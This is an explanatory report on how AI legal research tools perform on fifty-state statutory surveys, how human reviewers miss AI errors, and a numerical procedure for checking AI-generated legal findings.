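The table's last three columns apply each system's precision and recall to a hypothetical question where 20 of the 50 states have the law.

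| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | States rightly named | States wrongly named | States missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| Ordinary RAG | 66% | 57% | 81% | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 17 | 5 | 3 |

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a survey is complete. A tool that answered "no" for every state would be 60% accurate on the imaginary question, slightly better than Westlaw AI, but it would miss every state where the answer is "yes". The benchmark probably has a similar share of "yes" answers, about 40%, based on Westlaw AI's precision, recall and 596 false positives. However, the paper's own baseline implies that half the answers are "yes".

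When listing the states that have a particular unemployment benefit rule, Westlaw AI included too many and Lexis+ AI too few. To qualify for the benefit, a worker needs enough wages in a "base period", usually the first four of the last five completed quarters. Someone who started work recently may fall short, so many states offer an alternative period, most often the last four completed quarters. The official survey lists 38 such states. Westlaw AI named 37 of them and 12 states not on the list. Lexis+ AI named 15 of them and 4 others, and STARA named 35 and 2 others.

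An analyst who reads every section that Westlaw AI cites can remove the wrong states and be left with a nearly complete list. Lexis+ AI misses 23 states, and reading the sections it cites would not reveal them. Westlaw AI's errors are therefore easier to fix for someone who plans to check every "yes", although a list of 49 states hardly narrows the search.

Afane and colleagues suggest that Westlaw AI may find related provisions without analysing what they do, and that Lexis+ AI favours speed over completeness. The companies don't disclose how their tools search, so these explanations remain uncertain. STARA is slower, taking about 3.3 hours to answer one question for all fifty states, or 50 minutes when it runs four tasks at once. The vendors advertise surveys in minutes.

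### Errors in the answer key

STARA answered "yes" 181 times where the benchmark's answer was "no". Afane and colleagues read the statutes behind all 181 and decided that STARA was right in 135 cases. Of the remaining answers, 44 were errors of reasoning and two cited another state's law. Crediting the 135 answers raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92% and its precision from 76% to 94%.

Many of the gaps concern whether a state will let people keep benefits that it overpaid. The official survey lists only financial hardship as a ground for this in California. But section 1375 of the state's Unemployment Insurance Code also covers cases where the claimant was not at fault and recovery would be "against equity and good conscience", and cases where an employer induced the overpayment. The survey lists ten states with programs that let people start a business while receiving benefits. STARA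 found nine of those and five more.

The error counts imply that the official survey, which took six lawyers six months, contained about 655 of at least 790 provisions on these questions, or at most 83%. This assumes that all 135 corrections are right.

Some of the corrections are debatable. Missouri's statute creates an alternative base period, but parts of it depend on a federal stimulus act of 2009, so the lawyers may have left it out on purpose. The researchers counted Minnesota as having a self-employment program because it has one that works in much the same way. Colorado's statute reduces benefits only for certain retirement payments, and the researchers inferred that the state ignores others. The survey therefore probably contains somewhat fewer than 135 real mistakes, though omissions like California's are hard to explain away.

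The U.S. Department of Labor doesn't present the survey as definitive. It told readers of the 2011 edition to consult the state statutes and asked the states to send corrections. In a note, the U.S. Department of Labor (2010) warned that publication deadlines might have kept some new laws out of the survey, including ones that created alternative base periods.

Other surveys by people have had the same trouble. Stanford HAI's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025) reports that in the 1970s Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a law professor, had a large group of students search the U.S. Code for provisions that discriminated by sex. They used 59 keywords, and their report called the list "extensive, but not exhaustive". In the 1980s the Justice Department spent two years trying to count federal crimes and ended with an estimate of about 3,000.

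### Whether the ranking holds

The researchers had a stake in the result, because Daniel Ho co-wrote this study and the papers that introduced STARA and LaborBench. The team also decided which of STARA's apparent errors were really gaps in the official survey, and other lawyers might have decided the close cases differently.

Only STARA's full results were corrected, so its score of 92% isn't comparable with the other tools' scores. A check of three sample questions found that 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives were right, as were 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8. The full set of questions probably contains more correct results that were marked wrong.

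Still, these corrections are unlikely to change the ranking. If Westlaw AI had answered "yes" in all 135 of the corrected cases, its accuracy would rise by about eight percentage points, to 66%. Lexis+ AI could gain at most about four points from the same corrections, because it had only 97 apparent false positives. Either tool might also have found provisions that both STARA and the lawyers missed, but Westlaw AI would need hundreds of them to catch up.

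The comparison was also unequal because Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per question, against 5,000 for Lexis+ AI, so the researchers had to cut most of the background. For a question about farm workers, STARA and Lexis+ AI received over 1,500 characters of explanation, including what counts as a farm. The cuts probably made Westlaw AI somewhat less accurate, but its customers face the same limit. The limit can't explain the omissions by Lexis+ AI, which received the full text.

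Two prompts in the appendix also don't match. The original question is about alcohol and drug testing, but what should be its shortened version for Westlaw AI is about gross misconduct and previous employers. Either the table pairs the wrong prompts or Westlaw AI had to answer a different question.

STARA had help that an ordinary user might not have, because the researchers restricted its search to unemployment law and wrote a keyword filter for each batch of five questions. But the filters probably caused many of its omissions. Of the 69 omissions the paper reports, 24 came from two questions, about part-time work and coverage of nonprofit employers, on which states' wording varies widely. STARA also searched only statutes, so it couldn't find rules like Utah's on part-time work. A version that also searched regulations would probably miss less.

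The scores also don't show whether the citations are right, since a tool can apparently score a point for a state while citing the wrong law. On food-stamp debts, Lexis+ AI named only three states, and the researchers counted all three as correct. But its entry for New Hampshire cited a statute about self-employment assistance, with a note that the statute did not explicitly address food-stamp debts.

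### Newer products and models

Thomson Reuters replied publicly to the Stanford test of 2024, but neither it nor LexisNexis seems to have replied publicly to the 2026 study. LexisNexis renamed Lexis+ AI in February 2026, according to its *Lexis+ with Protégé*. Simon (2026), in *LexisNexis Semiannual Update January 2025*, describes a survey feature that covers statutes and administrative codes, links its citations and lets users choose which states to include. Thomson Reuters has added a guided workflow for surveys, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches CoCounsel Legal with Agentic AI and Deep Research Capabilities* (2025). None of these announcements gives a figure for recall.

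A small trial suggests that omissions are still a problem. UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026) compares the newer Lexis feature with Westlaw's AI survey tool on one request to survey the law on intentional infliction of emotional distress. The Lexis tool returned "no statutes or regulations identified" for most states. Westlaw's tool returned results for more jurisdictions but had no entry for Mississippi, although the Lexis tool did. An older Westlaw product, which uses an index of related terms instead of generative AI, returned results for all fifty states. The library didn't check all of those results, so some may have been irrelevant.

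The lawyers and AI products in the Vals AI test of July 2025 also had trouble with surveys, scoring 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions about more than one jurisdiction than on the rest. On the only question that asked for a fifty-state survey, Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct and complete answers but cited few sources, so a reader would have to look up most of the state laws again to verify the answers.

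Models that answer from memory can also fill a row with another state's law, so a survey can look complete, with no blank rows, when some of its entries are wrong. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for three income limits in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, in every state and the District of Columbia. The models had no search tools and used little or no reasoning. For 25 of the 153 items, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same wrong answer in two separate runs, and that answer matched another state's current limit. For infants in New Mexico, for example, it gave New York's limit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the same kind of repeated error for 10 items.

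Feng also shows why a test like this needs a thorough answer key. Claude's figure for parents in Oklahoma matched Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's limit in 2018, so Claude may have given an outdated figure. Counting every match with another state would have raised the totals from 25 to 47 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 10 to 37 for Claude.

### Making a survey more complete

Before running a survey, an analyst should define the question precisely enough that two people would fill in the table the same way. This includes setting the date and deciding whether to count expired rules that remain in a code, like Michigan's old benefit formula. Afane and colleagues attribute many of STARA's 44 reasoning errors to questions that left this open.

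The question also needs a rule for partial answers. Colorado lets some people look only for part-time work, but they need medical proof that they can't work full-time. A survey of states that allow part-time searches could reasonably include or exclude Colorado, so a separate column for conditions is better than a plain "yes".

The "no such law" rows need a separate check next. It helps to replace that phrase with a description of the search, such as "nothing found in the statutes as of June 1; regulations not searched". In a survey of emotional distress law, "no statutes or regulations identified" may be accurate for most states, but a reader could conclude that people there can't sue. They usually can, because courts created that right without a statute.

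For each of these rows, the analyst can search again with different terms, including older names, and then look in the regulations and the agency's guidance. Wyoming's statute lets a commission set a different base period by regulation. STARA wrongly counted that power as an alternative base period, but the analyst would still need to search the commission's regulations before recording a firm "no" for Wyoming. If there are too many rows to search again, searching a random sample will at least show whether omissions are common.

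Running the survey in two ways can show which answers need checking. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI three questions about eight states, first in a survey of every state and then for three states at a time. Half of the 24 answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% (16 correct) to 83% (20 correct). Since each answer was either yes or no, these figures imply that all 12 unchanged answers were correct. Of the 12 that changed, the three-state version was right on eight and the full survey on four.

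A tool can give the same answer twice and still be wrong. Westlaw AI answered "yes" to all 24 questions both times and was wrong on seven. In Feng's test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer twice on 142 items, and 62 of those answers were wrong. Comparing two different tools is probably safer than asking one tool twice, because two tools are less likely to make the same mistake.

An analyst can also use two separate searches to estimate roughly how much both missed. Suppose the analyst confirms 20 states from one search and 18 from another, with 15 on both lists. The second search found 15 of the first one's 20, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the states with the law, there are 18 ÷ 0.75 = 24 such states. The two lists together have 23, so about one is still missing. The same calculation for STARA and the official survey gives an estimate of about 20 provisions that both missed. The true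 number is probably higher, because different searches tend to miss the same oddly worded provisions.

An official survey is a good second list to compare with the tool's, but when the two differ, the analyst should read the law instead of assuming that the tool is wrong. The analyst should also check whether the law has changed since the survey's date. For unemployment insurance, the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Law Information* page has a separate report on recent amendments to state laws and regulations.

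## Whether human reviewers catch the errors that remain

A person makes the final decision, however an analyst combines searches, official lists and checking software. Courts insist on this, and even people who would limit checking assume that a person who checks will find the errors. Researchers have hardly tested that assumption in law, and results from other fields are mixed.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, distinguishes two kinds of mistake that this bias causes. A reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting something false that the machine produced, and an error of omission by overlooking a problem because the machine missed it too.

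Suppose a tool wrongly reports that § 421.11 lets Michigan deduct food-stamp debts, and an analyst copies this into a memo. This is an error of commission, which the analyst could have prevented by reading the section. The analyst then runs the memo through a citation checker that covers only cases and, when it flags nothing, assumes that the memo's claims about statutes are correct too. This is an error of omission, which is harder to prevent because nothing prompts the analyst to look again.

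A draft can also leave out an important authority. *From Process to Evidence* reports that a New York judge used the term "jurisdictional slippage" for AI-generated filings that ignore binding decisions of the state's Appellate Division. The paper measures reviewers by how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

### Law students with an AI assistant

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which practising lawyers checked AI summaries of statutes for planted errors. The closest legal trial is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), part of the Stanford project with the Los Angeles court. It used an AI assistant's real mistakes instead of planted ones.

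When a company sues over a debt it has bought, California law requires the court to check the claim before ruling for the company, even if the debtor doesn't respond. For example, the company must prove the date of the last payment and must have sued within four years of it. The researchers' assistant reads the case file, recommends whether each requirement is met, and quotes the passages it relied on. It was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement.

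After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Some had the assistant and others worked alone. The table shows how many defective cases each group caught, calculated from the published rates. Each group made 204 case reviews.

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without the assistant | Caught with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 |
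| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Request matches the original complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) |

Students who used the assistant missed about one defect in six, compared with one in four for students who worked without it. The assistant also reduced false alarms. About half of the rejections by students who used it were correct on these requirements, compared with a third for the other students. Students with the assistant also spent 26% less time per requirement.

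Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but on most of the requirements, Worledge and colleagues found a few cases that unaided students had judged correctly and assisted students got wrong by accepting the assistant's recommendation. The assistant's correct recommendations prevented more errors than its wrong ones caused, so students did better overall with it. A less accurate assistant could cause more errors than it prevents.

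These results are probably better than an analyst checking a summary of the law should expect. The students had a checklist, so they knew what to look for even if the assistant had missed it. They also compared facts with documents, such as a date in a complaint with a date in an account statement, and seldom had to interpret a statute.

The court's record is worse. Its staff weren't using the assistant, and they spend about four minutes on each case. The court granted all 92 requests for default judgment in a sample, but the researchers found that six had defects that should have prevented any judgment. Human review can therefore be unreliable even without automation bias, simply because people are in a hurry.

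### Doctors with wrong advice

Medicine has better experiments with deliberate errors. In one by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to epocrates, between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, and 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to address the errors adequately. So only about a quarter to a third of the doctors caught a typical error, although 75% considered the drafts safe.

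*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* adds that these doctors caught omissions about as often as plain factual errors. Language models, by contrast, are much worse at noticing omissions. The doctors may have done better because they know from experience what a reply to a patient should contain. A lawyer checking a summary of an unfamiliar statute doesn't have similar experience to rely on. Four faulty drafts are also too few to establish that doctors catch both kinds of error equally often.

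Experience makes people less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

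An analyst who gets ten good answers from a new tool on ten easy questions is in much the same position as those radiologists. But the experiment's results can't be used to predict how reviewers will perform in legal work, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and reading an image requires judgment that looking up a section number does not.

Human review works well in some settings. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human checking of notes made by speech-recognition software reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A garbled word in a transcript often looks wrong, which may make it easier to catch than a false statement about a statute.

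How hard a summary is to check also seems to affect whether reviewers catch its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output gets harder to verify. If lawyers behave the same way, they will catch an invented section number more often than an omitted exception. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* said that misleading summaries are harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

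### What reduces over-reliance

Showing people the evidence has more support in legal work than any other aid. Worledge and colleagues had their assistant show quotations because earlier studies had found that people rely less on wrong answers when they can check them against a source. But every student with the assistant got the quotations, so the trial didn't measure how much the quotations themselves helped.

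*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of helping people read a legal complaint, in an experiment with 206 law students. AI highlighting in the complaint itself reduced the time needed by about 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. The experiment didn't count missed errors, but it suggests that a tool can save time by directing people to the important parts of a text without replacing the text.

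Explanations without evidence are less useful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that such explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. This especially concerns citation checkers because GPT-5 often justified a wrong page reference by describing words that weren't on the page.

Rewards and feedback have a larger effect. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Their third experiment had 450 participants, half of whom earned 20 cents for a correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. PsyPost reports that the rewards and feedback raised how often people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%, which means they still followed more than half of it.

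Legal researchers rarely get feedback on the errors they miss. An analyst who misreports a statute may never find out, and may trust the language model more each time nobody complains. A manager could provide some feedback by slipping known errors into drafts and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Nobody seems to have tested this with legal text.

Warning people about AI errors doesn't always make them check for those errors. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University study in which researchers warned students about ChatGPT's inaccurate summaries of academic sources and its trouble with complex maths. The warning about summaries made students significantly more likely to check them, but the warning about maths had no significant effect. Some students said they already trusted AI with maths, and some said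 they had too little time. A firm's general reminder to "check AI output" will probably prompt less checking than a warning about a specific weakness, such as definitions in distant sections.

People often recommend that reviewers read the statute and decide what it means before seeing the machine's summary, so that they notice when the summary disagrees. No trial in a legal setting seems to have tested this directly, but two experiments show that it isn't a reliable safeguard.

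In a simulation of drone warfare that Scientific American also describes, participants first classified people in images as civilians or enemy combatants, mostly correctly. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and when it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions. A lawyer checking a summary, by contrast, can reread the statute. In the Minnesota trial of memo writing, students revised their own memos with AI at the end. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that weaker drafts often improved but stronger ones sometimes got worse, so some students accepted changes that damaged a good analysis they had reached by themselves.

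Deciding before seeing the tool's answer may still help if the reviewer writes down their own answer with its section number and rereads the statute or regulation whenever the tool's answer differs. This uses some of the time the tool saves.

### What law students say about their own checking

People who have encountered fabricated citations might become more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* examined this in a survey of 380 Indian law students, of whom 160 had encountered fabricated citations several times, 140 occasionally, and 80 never. Students rated how often they checked AI citations against a proper law report. The average was 4.2 out of 5 among those who had encountered fabrications several times and 2.8 among those who never had.

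The survey asked everyone at a single point in time, so it can't show whether encountering a fabricated citation teaches students to check or whether students who check are more likely to notice one. A student who never checks citations will rarely discover that one is fabricated, so some of the 80 students who reported no encounters may have met several without noticing.

The scores are also self-reported. Some students will exaggerate because they know they are supposed to check, and others will misremember. One student who "often" checks may only search for a case name, while another may read the judgment. The survey didn't test whether any of them could find an error. The sample wasn't random, so the averages may not hold for Indian law students in general, let alone for practising lawyers.

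About 82% of the students knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court could lead to contempt proceedings, yet 53% said they checked AI output only "sometimes". Since people tend to overstate good habits, the true level of checking is probably lower. Most of the students (71%) had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. A better study would give students a memo with ten planted errors and count how many they found.

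### False references in government reports

In practice, several governments have published documents with false references that their reviewers missed. South Africa's draft national AI policy is the clearest case. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* reports that civil servants took part in the drafting, experts were consulted and the minister reviewed the draft. The cabinet approved it on March 25, 2026, and the government published it for comment on April 10.

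The news outlet News24 then checked the bibliography and found that at least 6 of the 67 academic references were to articles that don't exist. The journals were real, but editors at three of them confirmed that their journals had never published the articles. On April 27 the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy and promised consequences for those responsible. He thought the most plausible explanation was that the drafters had used generative AI and not verified the references. A cabinet doesn't normally check footnotes, so its approval is little evidence of whether anyone had checked these.

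The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a similar problem with its reports on current threats. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* reports that outside researchers found 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in one of them. ENISA later corrected some of the links in a revised version. The error rate of about 5% is lower than South Africa's 9%, but the two aren't comparable because ENISA's figure covers incorrect footnotes of any kind, while South Africa's is a minimum that covers only invented articles.

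The White House's 2025 report on children's health cited studies that don't exist and attributed others to the wrong people. The Washington Post found the marker "oaicite", a trace of OpenAI's tools, in dozens of the report's footnotes. A text search for that word would have alerted a reviewer to the problem. The White House later replaced the report with a corrected version. It is unclear who checked the references in either this report or the ENISA report before publication.

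### Deloitte's report for Australia

The best-documented example involves academic references as well as a summary of a court case. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that penalizes welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's final report is dated July 4, 2025.

In a letter that the Department of Finance has released, Deloitte explained that, just before finishing, its team used generative AI to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about the government's unlawful automated debt collection, known as robo-debt. Staff had been trained to check all AI output against the sources. Deloitte wrote that they did check it and corrected some errors, but that "not all were identified".

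Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive gave a less favourable account, accepting in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts can be true if someone looked over the output but skipped steps that the firm required, so we can't tell whether the errors got past a careful review or a careless one. A written rule doesn't ensure a careful review. One of the law firms in *Withers* had a policy requiring independent verification, but its lawyer still filed invented cases.

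Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. He told Accounting Times that he could tell from the titles that the works were invented, "because I work in the area and I know my colleagues' work". Apparently, neither Deloitte nor the department had noticed the errors before a journalist took the findings to the department on August 22, 2025.

The report also contained an invented quotation from *Amato*. A copy of the Australian Financial Review's story in the AI Incident Database says Deloitte attributed two sentences about the burden of proving a debt to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's decision. The decision has no such paragraphs, and the report misspelled the judge's name. Deloitte partly confirmed this in a letter released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The firm said its summary of *Amato* "contained errors"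 and that it had revised the summary, but it didn't mention a quotation.

If the AI added the quotation while shortening the summary, it is a useful warning. Shortening a finished summary seems safer than researching the law, so a reviewer who had approved the longer version might not compare the shorter one with the court's decision.

In a letter of September 8, 2025, the department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment, A$97,587.11 including tax. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) says the Finance Department confirmed a refund of A$97,587 at a Senate hearing. That is about 22% of the A$440,000 contract. The $290,000 reported in Fortune (2025) is the value of the whole contract in U.S. dollars, not the refund.

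The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected report in October 2025, after what Deloitte called a comprehensive independent review under its chief risk officer. That version still needed corrections, which appeared on February 3, 2026 (*Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025). *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) reports that the partner responsible was leaving the firm and that the Finance Department was checking the quality of Deloitte's other government work.

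In November 2025, journalists in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, found that Deloitte's plan for the province's health workforce also cited papers that don't exist. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it would correct the citations.

### No opposing counsel

Like the sanctioned court filings, these cases show that review can miss errors, but not how often. Academic publishing gives a rough idea of how common missed errors are. The Next Web reports that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, examined more than 4,000 papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. All had been through expert review, but at least 53, a little over 1%, contained invented citations. We still can't tell what share of such papers the reviewers caught, because we don't know how many they rejected or had corrected.

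Most of the known faults in government documents are in academic references, not in statements about statutes. That may be because policy reports cite more research than law, or because a journalist can expose an invented paper more easily than a misread statute.

The opposing party in a court case has a reason to look for mistakes in a filing, and the judge may look up the authorities it cites. Even so, neither side in *Withers* noticed the other's invented cases. A policy paper has no reader with either role. South Africa's public comment period let outsiders object before the policy took effect, but many internal memos never go through public comment.

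For one of the Australian errors, a bibliography check could have corrected the source's title without revealing that the report misrepresented its content. Deloitte cited a real article by Terry Carney, a scholar of social security law, under the wrong title and in support of a point about modular software design. According to the journalist's query to the department, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

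## A checking procedure worked through with numbers

Auditors and law reviews checked documents line by line long before language models existed, and an analyst can borrow most of a procedure from them. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes its process in *The Rigorous Process for Producing Fact-Based Information* (2019). Its teams link every sentence of a draft report to the evidence for it, a step called indexing. In the next step, called referencing, an analyst who did not work on the report follows each link, weighs the evidence, and accepts or rejects the sentence.

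Referencing also covers statements about the law. In a GAO interview (2025), the agency's chief quality officer, Tim Bowling, gives the example of a sentence saying that a certain act created a program. The referencer checks the act's name against the team's papers.

GAO also sets standards for other government auditors in a manual known as the Yellow Book, most recently revised as *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). The manual doesn't require referencing, but *Report Content*, a part of the manual, calls it "one way" to produce an accurate report.

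American law reviews, which students edit, have a similar routine called cite-checking. Dickerson (2000), in *Citation Frustrations — and Solutions*, divides it into four tasks: confirming that the article is accurate, putting citations in the right form, checking that the authorities are still good law, and correcting the grammar. The first matters most here. Boston College Law Library's *Resources for Research Assistants* defines it as confirming that every statement has an appropriate source and that the source says what the author claims.

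An editor then rechecks one source in every ten footnotes, or one in every five if problems appear. Some journals recheck every quotation because they find many errors and readers can easily spot a misquotation.

### What these methods catch

Nobody seems to have published a recall figure for either method. Bowling says GAO has not had to withdraw a report in his 24 years in the job, and that outside reviewers have never found an inaccuracy. According to GAO (2025), those reviewers come from other countries' audit offices and pick reports at random. This is a good record, but it is the agency's own account. A report can also contain a wrong section number without anyone withdrawing it.

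The evidence for law reviews comes from comparing them with other journals. *Mitigating Citation Errors in the Interlibrary Loan System* (Dewey and Zopfi-Jordan, 2023) describes law reviews, with their careful cite-checking, as a "rare exception" to the high rates of citation errors in most academic fields. In medicine, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of references in journals were used wrongly, and 11.9% were used wrongly in a major way. Cite-checking probably explains part of the difference, but legal authors may also make fewer mistakes before checking.

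Cite-checking can also leave the data behind an article unchecked. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Law Review Article Accuses Louisana Supreme Court Justices* discusses a Tulane Law Review article that was later found to have serious errors. The journal's editor-in-chief said that, to his knowledge, the cite-checkers had not examined the article's underlying database. Likewise, if a memo surveying statutes says that 31 states have a certain rule, someone has to check the table that produced the number as well as the memo's footnotes.

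### Nine steps for 1,000 findings

Suppose a team asks a model 28 questions about the law of each of the 50 states. Of the 1,400 answers, 1,000 cite a statute or regulation and 400 say the state has no such law. Dickerson's rule of thumb for law students is ten footnotes a day, so one person at that pace would need 100 days to read the 1,000 cited provisions. The team therefore starts with checks that software can do.

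1. Fix the question and the date. The team writes down the date on which the law must be in force and decides how to treat expired rules, exceptions and partial answers.
2. Require a citation to the exact section or subsection for each finding, along with the operative words, meaning the words that create the power, duty or exception.
3. Look up every section in the official code or regulations. A person investigates each failed lookup, since the database may be incomplete.
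4. Search the official text for the quoted words, ignoring only differences in spacing and punctuation.
5. Confirm that the text was in force on the chosen date. This comes before the next step because a claim can match an outdated section perfectly.
6. Have a model compare each claim with the official text, including any definitions and cross-referenced sections.
7. Have a person read every flagged finding, and every finding that an important decision depends on even if it has no flag. As in referencing, this person should not have worked on the draft.
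8. Read a random sample of the remaining findings.
9. Record the result of every check.

The wording of the question affects every later step. Afane and colleagues give the example of asking whether a state's definition of "employer" differs from the federal one. Two states can have the same wage threshold but different exemptions for farm workers, so the question has to specify which differences count. It should also not assume its answer. Bowling says GAO would turn down a request to explain why a program is "so badly run" and offer instead to examine how it is run.

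Requiring a model to quote the operative words makes some errors obvious. For the Michigan claim about food-stamp debts, the model would have to quote the sentence about sharing information, and a reader could see in seconds that it doesn't match the claim.

### What one checker leaves behind

Suppose the team has corrected everything that the lookups, text searches and date checks exposed, and 5% of the 1,000 findings are still wrong. The checking model in step 6 has 60% recall and a 13% false positive rate. Three formulas give the expected results:

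errors caught = findings × error rate × recall

errors left = findings × error rate × (1 − recall)

false alarms = findings × (1 − error rate) × false positive rate

The checker catches 50 × 0.60 = 30 of the 50 errors and misses 20. It also flags 950 × 0.13, or about 124, of the sound findings. The team has about 154 flags to read, and only about one in five marks a real error.

These rates come from tests on case law and are close to Verma's results for GPT-5.4 with reasoning on wrong page numbers in court opinions. A checker could do better or worse on statutes and regulations. The table applies some of Verma's other results to the same 1,000 findings.

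| Checker and test | Errors caught | Errors left | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, court opinions | 30 | 20 | 124 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, briefs | 41 | 9 | 137 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, court opinions | 18 | 32 | 39 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with stricter prompt, court opinions | 26 | 24 | 48 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with stricter prompt, briefs | 39 | 11 | 67 | 36% |

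On court opinions, Claude with the stricter prompt catches four fewer errors than GPT-5.4 but gives the team 74 flags to read instead of 154. The number of errors left varies from 9 to 32, so the team shouldn't rely heavily on any single row.

A flag helps only if the person who reads the finding recognizes the error. In the Los Angeles trial, law students with an AI assistant caught 84% of the defects in their cases. If the team's readers did equally well on the 30 errors that the first checker flagged, they would correct about 25, and 25 of the original 50 errors would remain instead of 20. Readers who see four false alarms for every real error may also grow careless and correct even fewer.

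### Why a second checker may add little

The obvious way to catch more errors is to add another checker. If two checks miss errors independently, the team can multiply the shares that they miss:

errors left = findings × error rate × (1 − first recall) × (1 − second recall)

If there are 50 errors and two checkers each catch 60% of the errors they see, 50 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 errors remain, down from 20 with one checker. This holds only if the second checker catches 60% of the errors the first one missed, and those are likely to be the hard ones.

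Suppose that 20 of the 50 errors depend on a definition in a distant section, like the meaning of "dwelling" in the mobile-home example, and that neither checker receives the definition. Each checker catches only the other 30 errors, for a recall of 60%. Using both checkers, or even ten like them, would still miss the same 20 errors.

Multiplying the miss rates also underestimates the number of missed errors when the blind spot is less extreme. Suppose that in half of the errors the cited section is on the right topic, and each checker catches only 30% of these. In the other half, the section is plainly irrelevant, and each checker catches 90%. Each checker's overall recall is again 60%. Even if the checkers' misses are independent within each half, both miss 25 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 12, of the first kind and almost none of the second. That is about 50% more than the eight that the formula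 predicts.

This pattern is plausible for language models, since Verma found that they tend to accept a source because it is on the right topic. But Verma tested the models separately, so the results don't show how many errors two models would both miss.

False alarms can accumulate even when the second checker finds nothing new. If a flag from either checker sends a finding to a reader, and their false alarms are unrelated, then:

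false alarms = findings × (1 − error rate) × [1 − (1 − first false positive rate) × (1 − second false positive rate)]

| Checks used | Errors caught | Errors left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 30 | 20 | 124 |
| Two with unrelated misses, reading every flag | 42 | 8 | 231 |
| Two with the same misses, reading every flag | 30 | 20 | 231 |
| Two with unrelated misses, reading only findings that both flag | 18 | 32 | 16 |

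In the third row, the team reads another 107 sound findings and catches no more errors. In the last row, more than half of the findings that both checkers flag are real errors, so a reader who is short of time can start with those.

Combining checks that work differently is safer. A text search for the quoted words isn't affected by whether a section is on the right topic, and a person who looks up the definitions can catch errors that a model missed because it didn't have them. To measure how often two checkers miss the same errors, the team can plant 40 known errors in old findings and count how many get past both.

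Human checks can also share a weakness. Dickerson advises editors to tell students that nobody will redo their work, because students who expect a second check feel less responsible for the first. The same could happen if a drafter relies on the checker, and the reader, reassured by the checker's flags, assumes that the drafter opened the statute.

### Sampling what nobody has read

With one checker, 846 findings have no flag. Suppose 100 of these are important enough to read anyway. If errors are spread evenly, about two of the 20 remaining errors are in that group, and about 18 are among the 746 findings that nobody has read. The team needs to check a sample to find this out.

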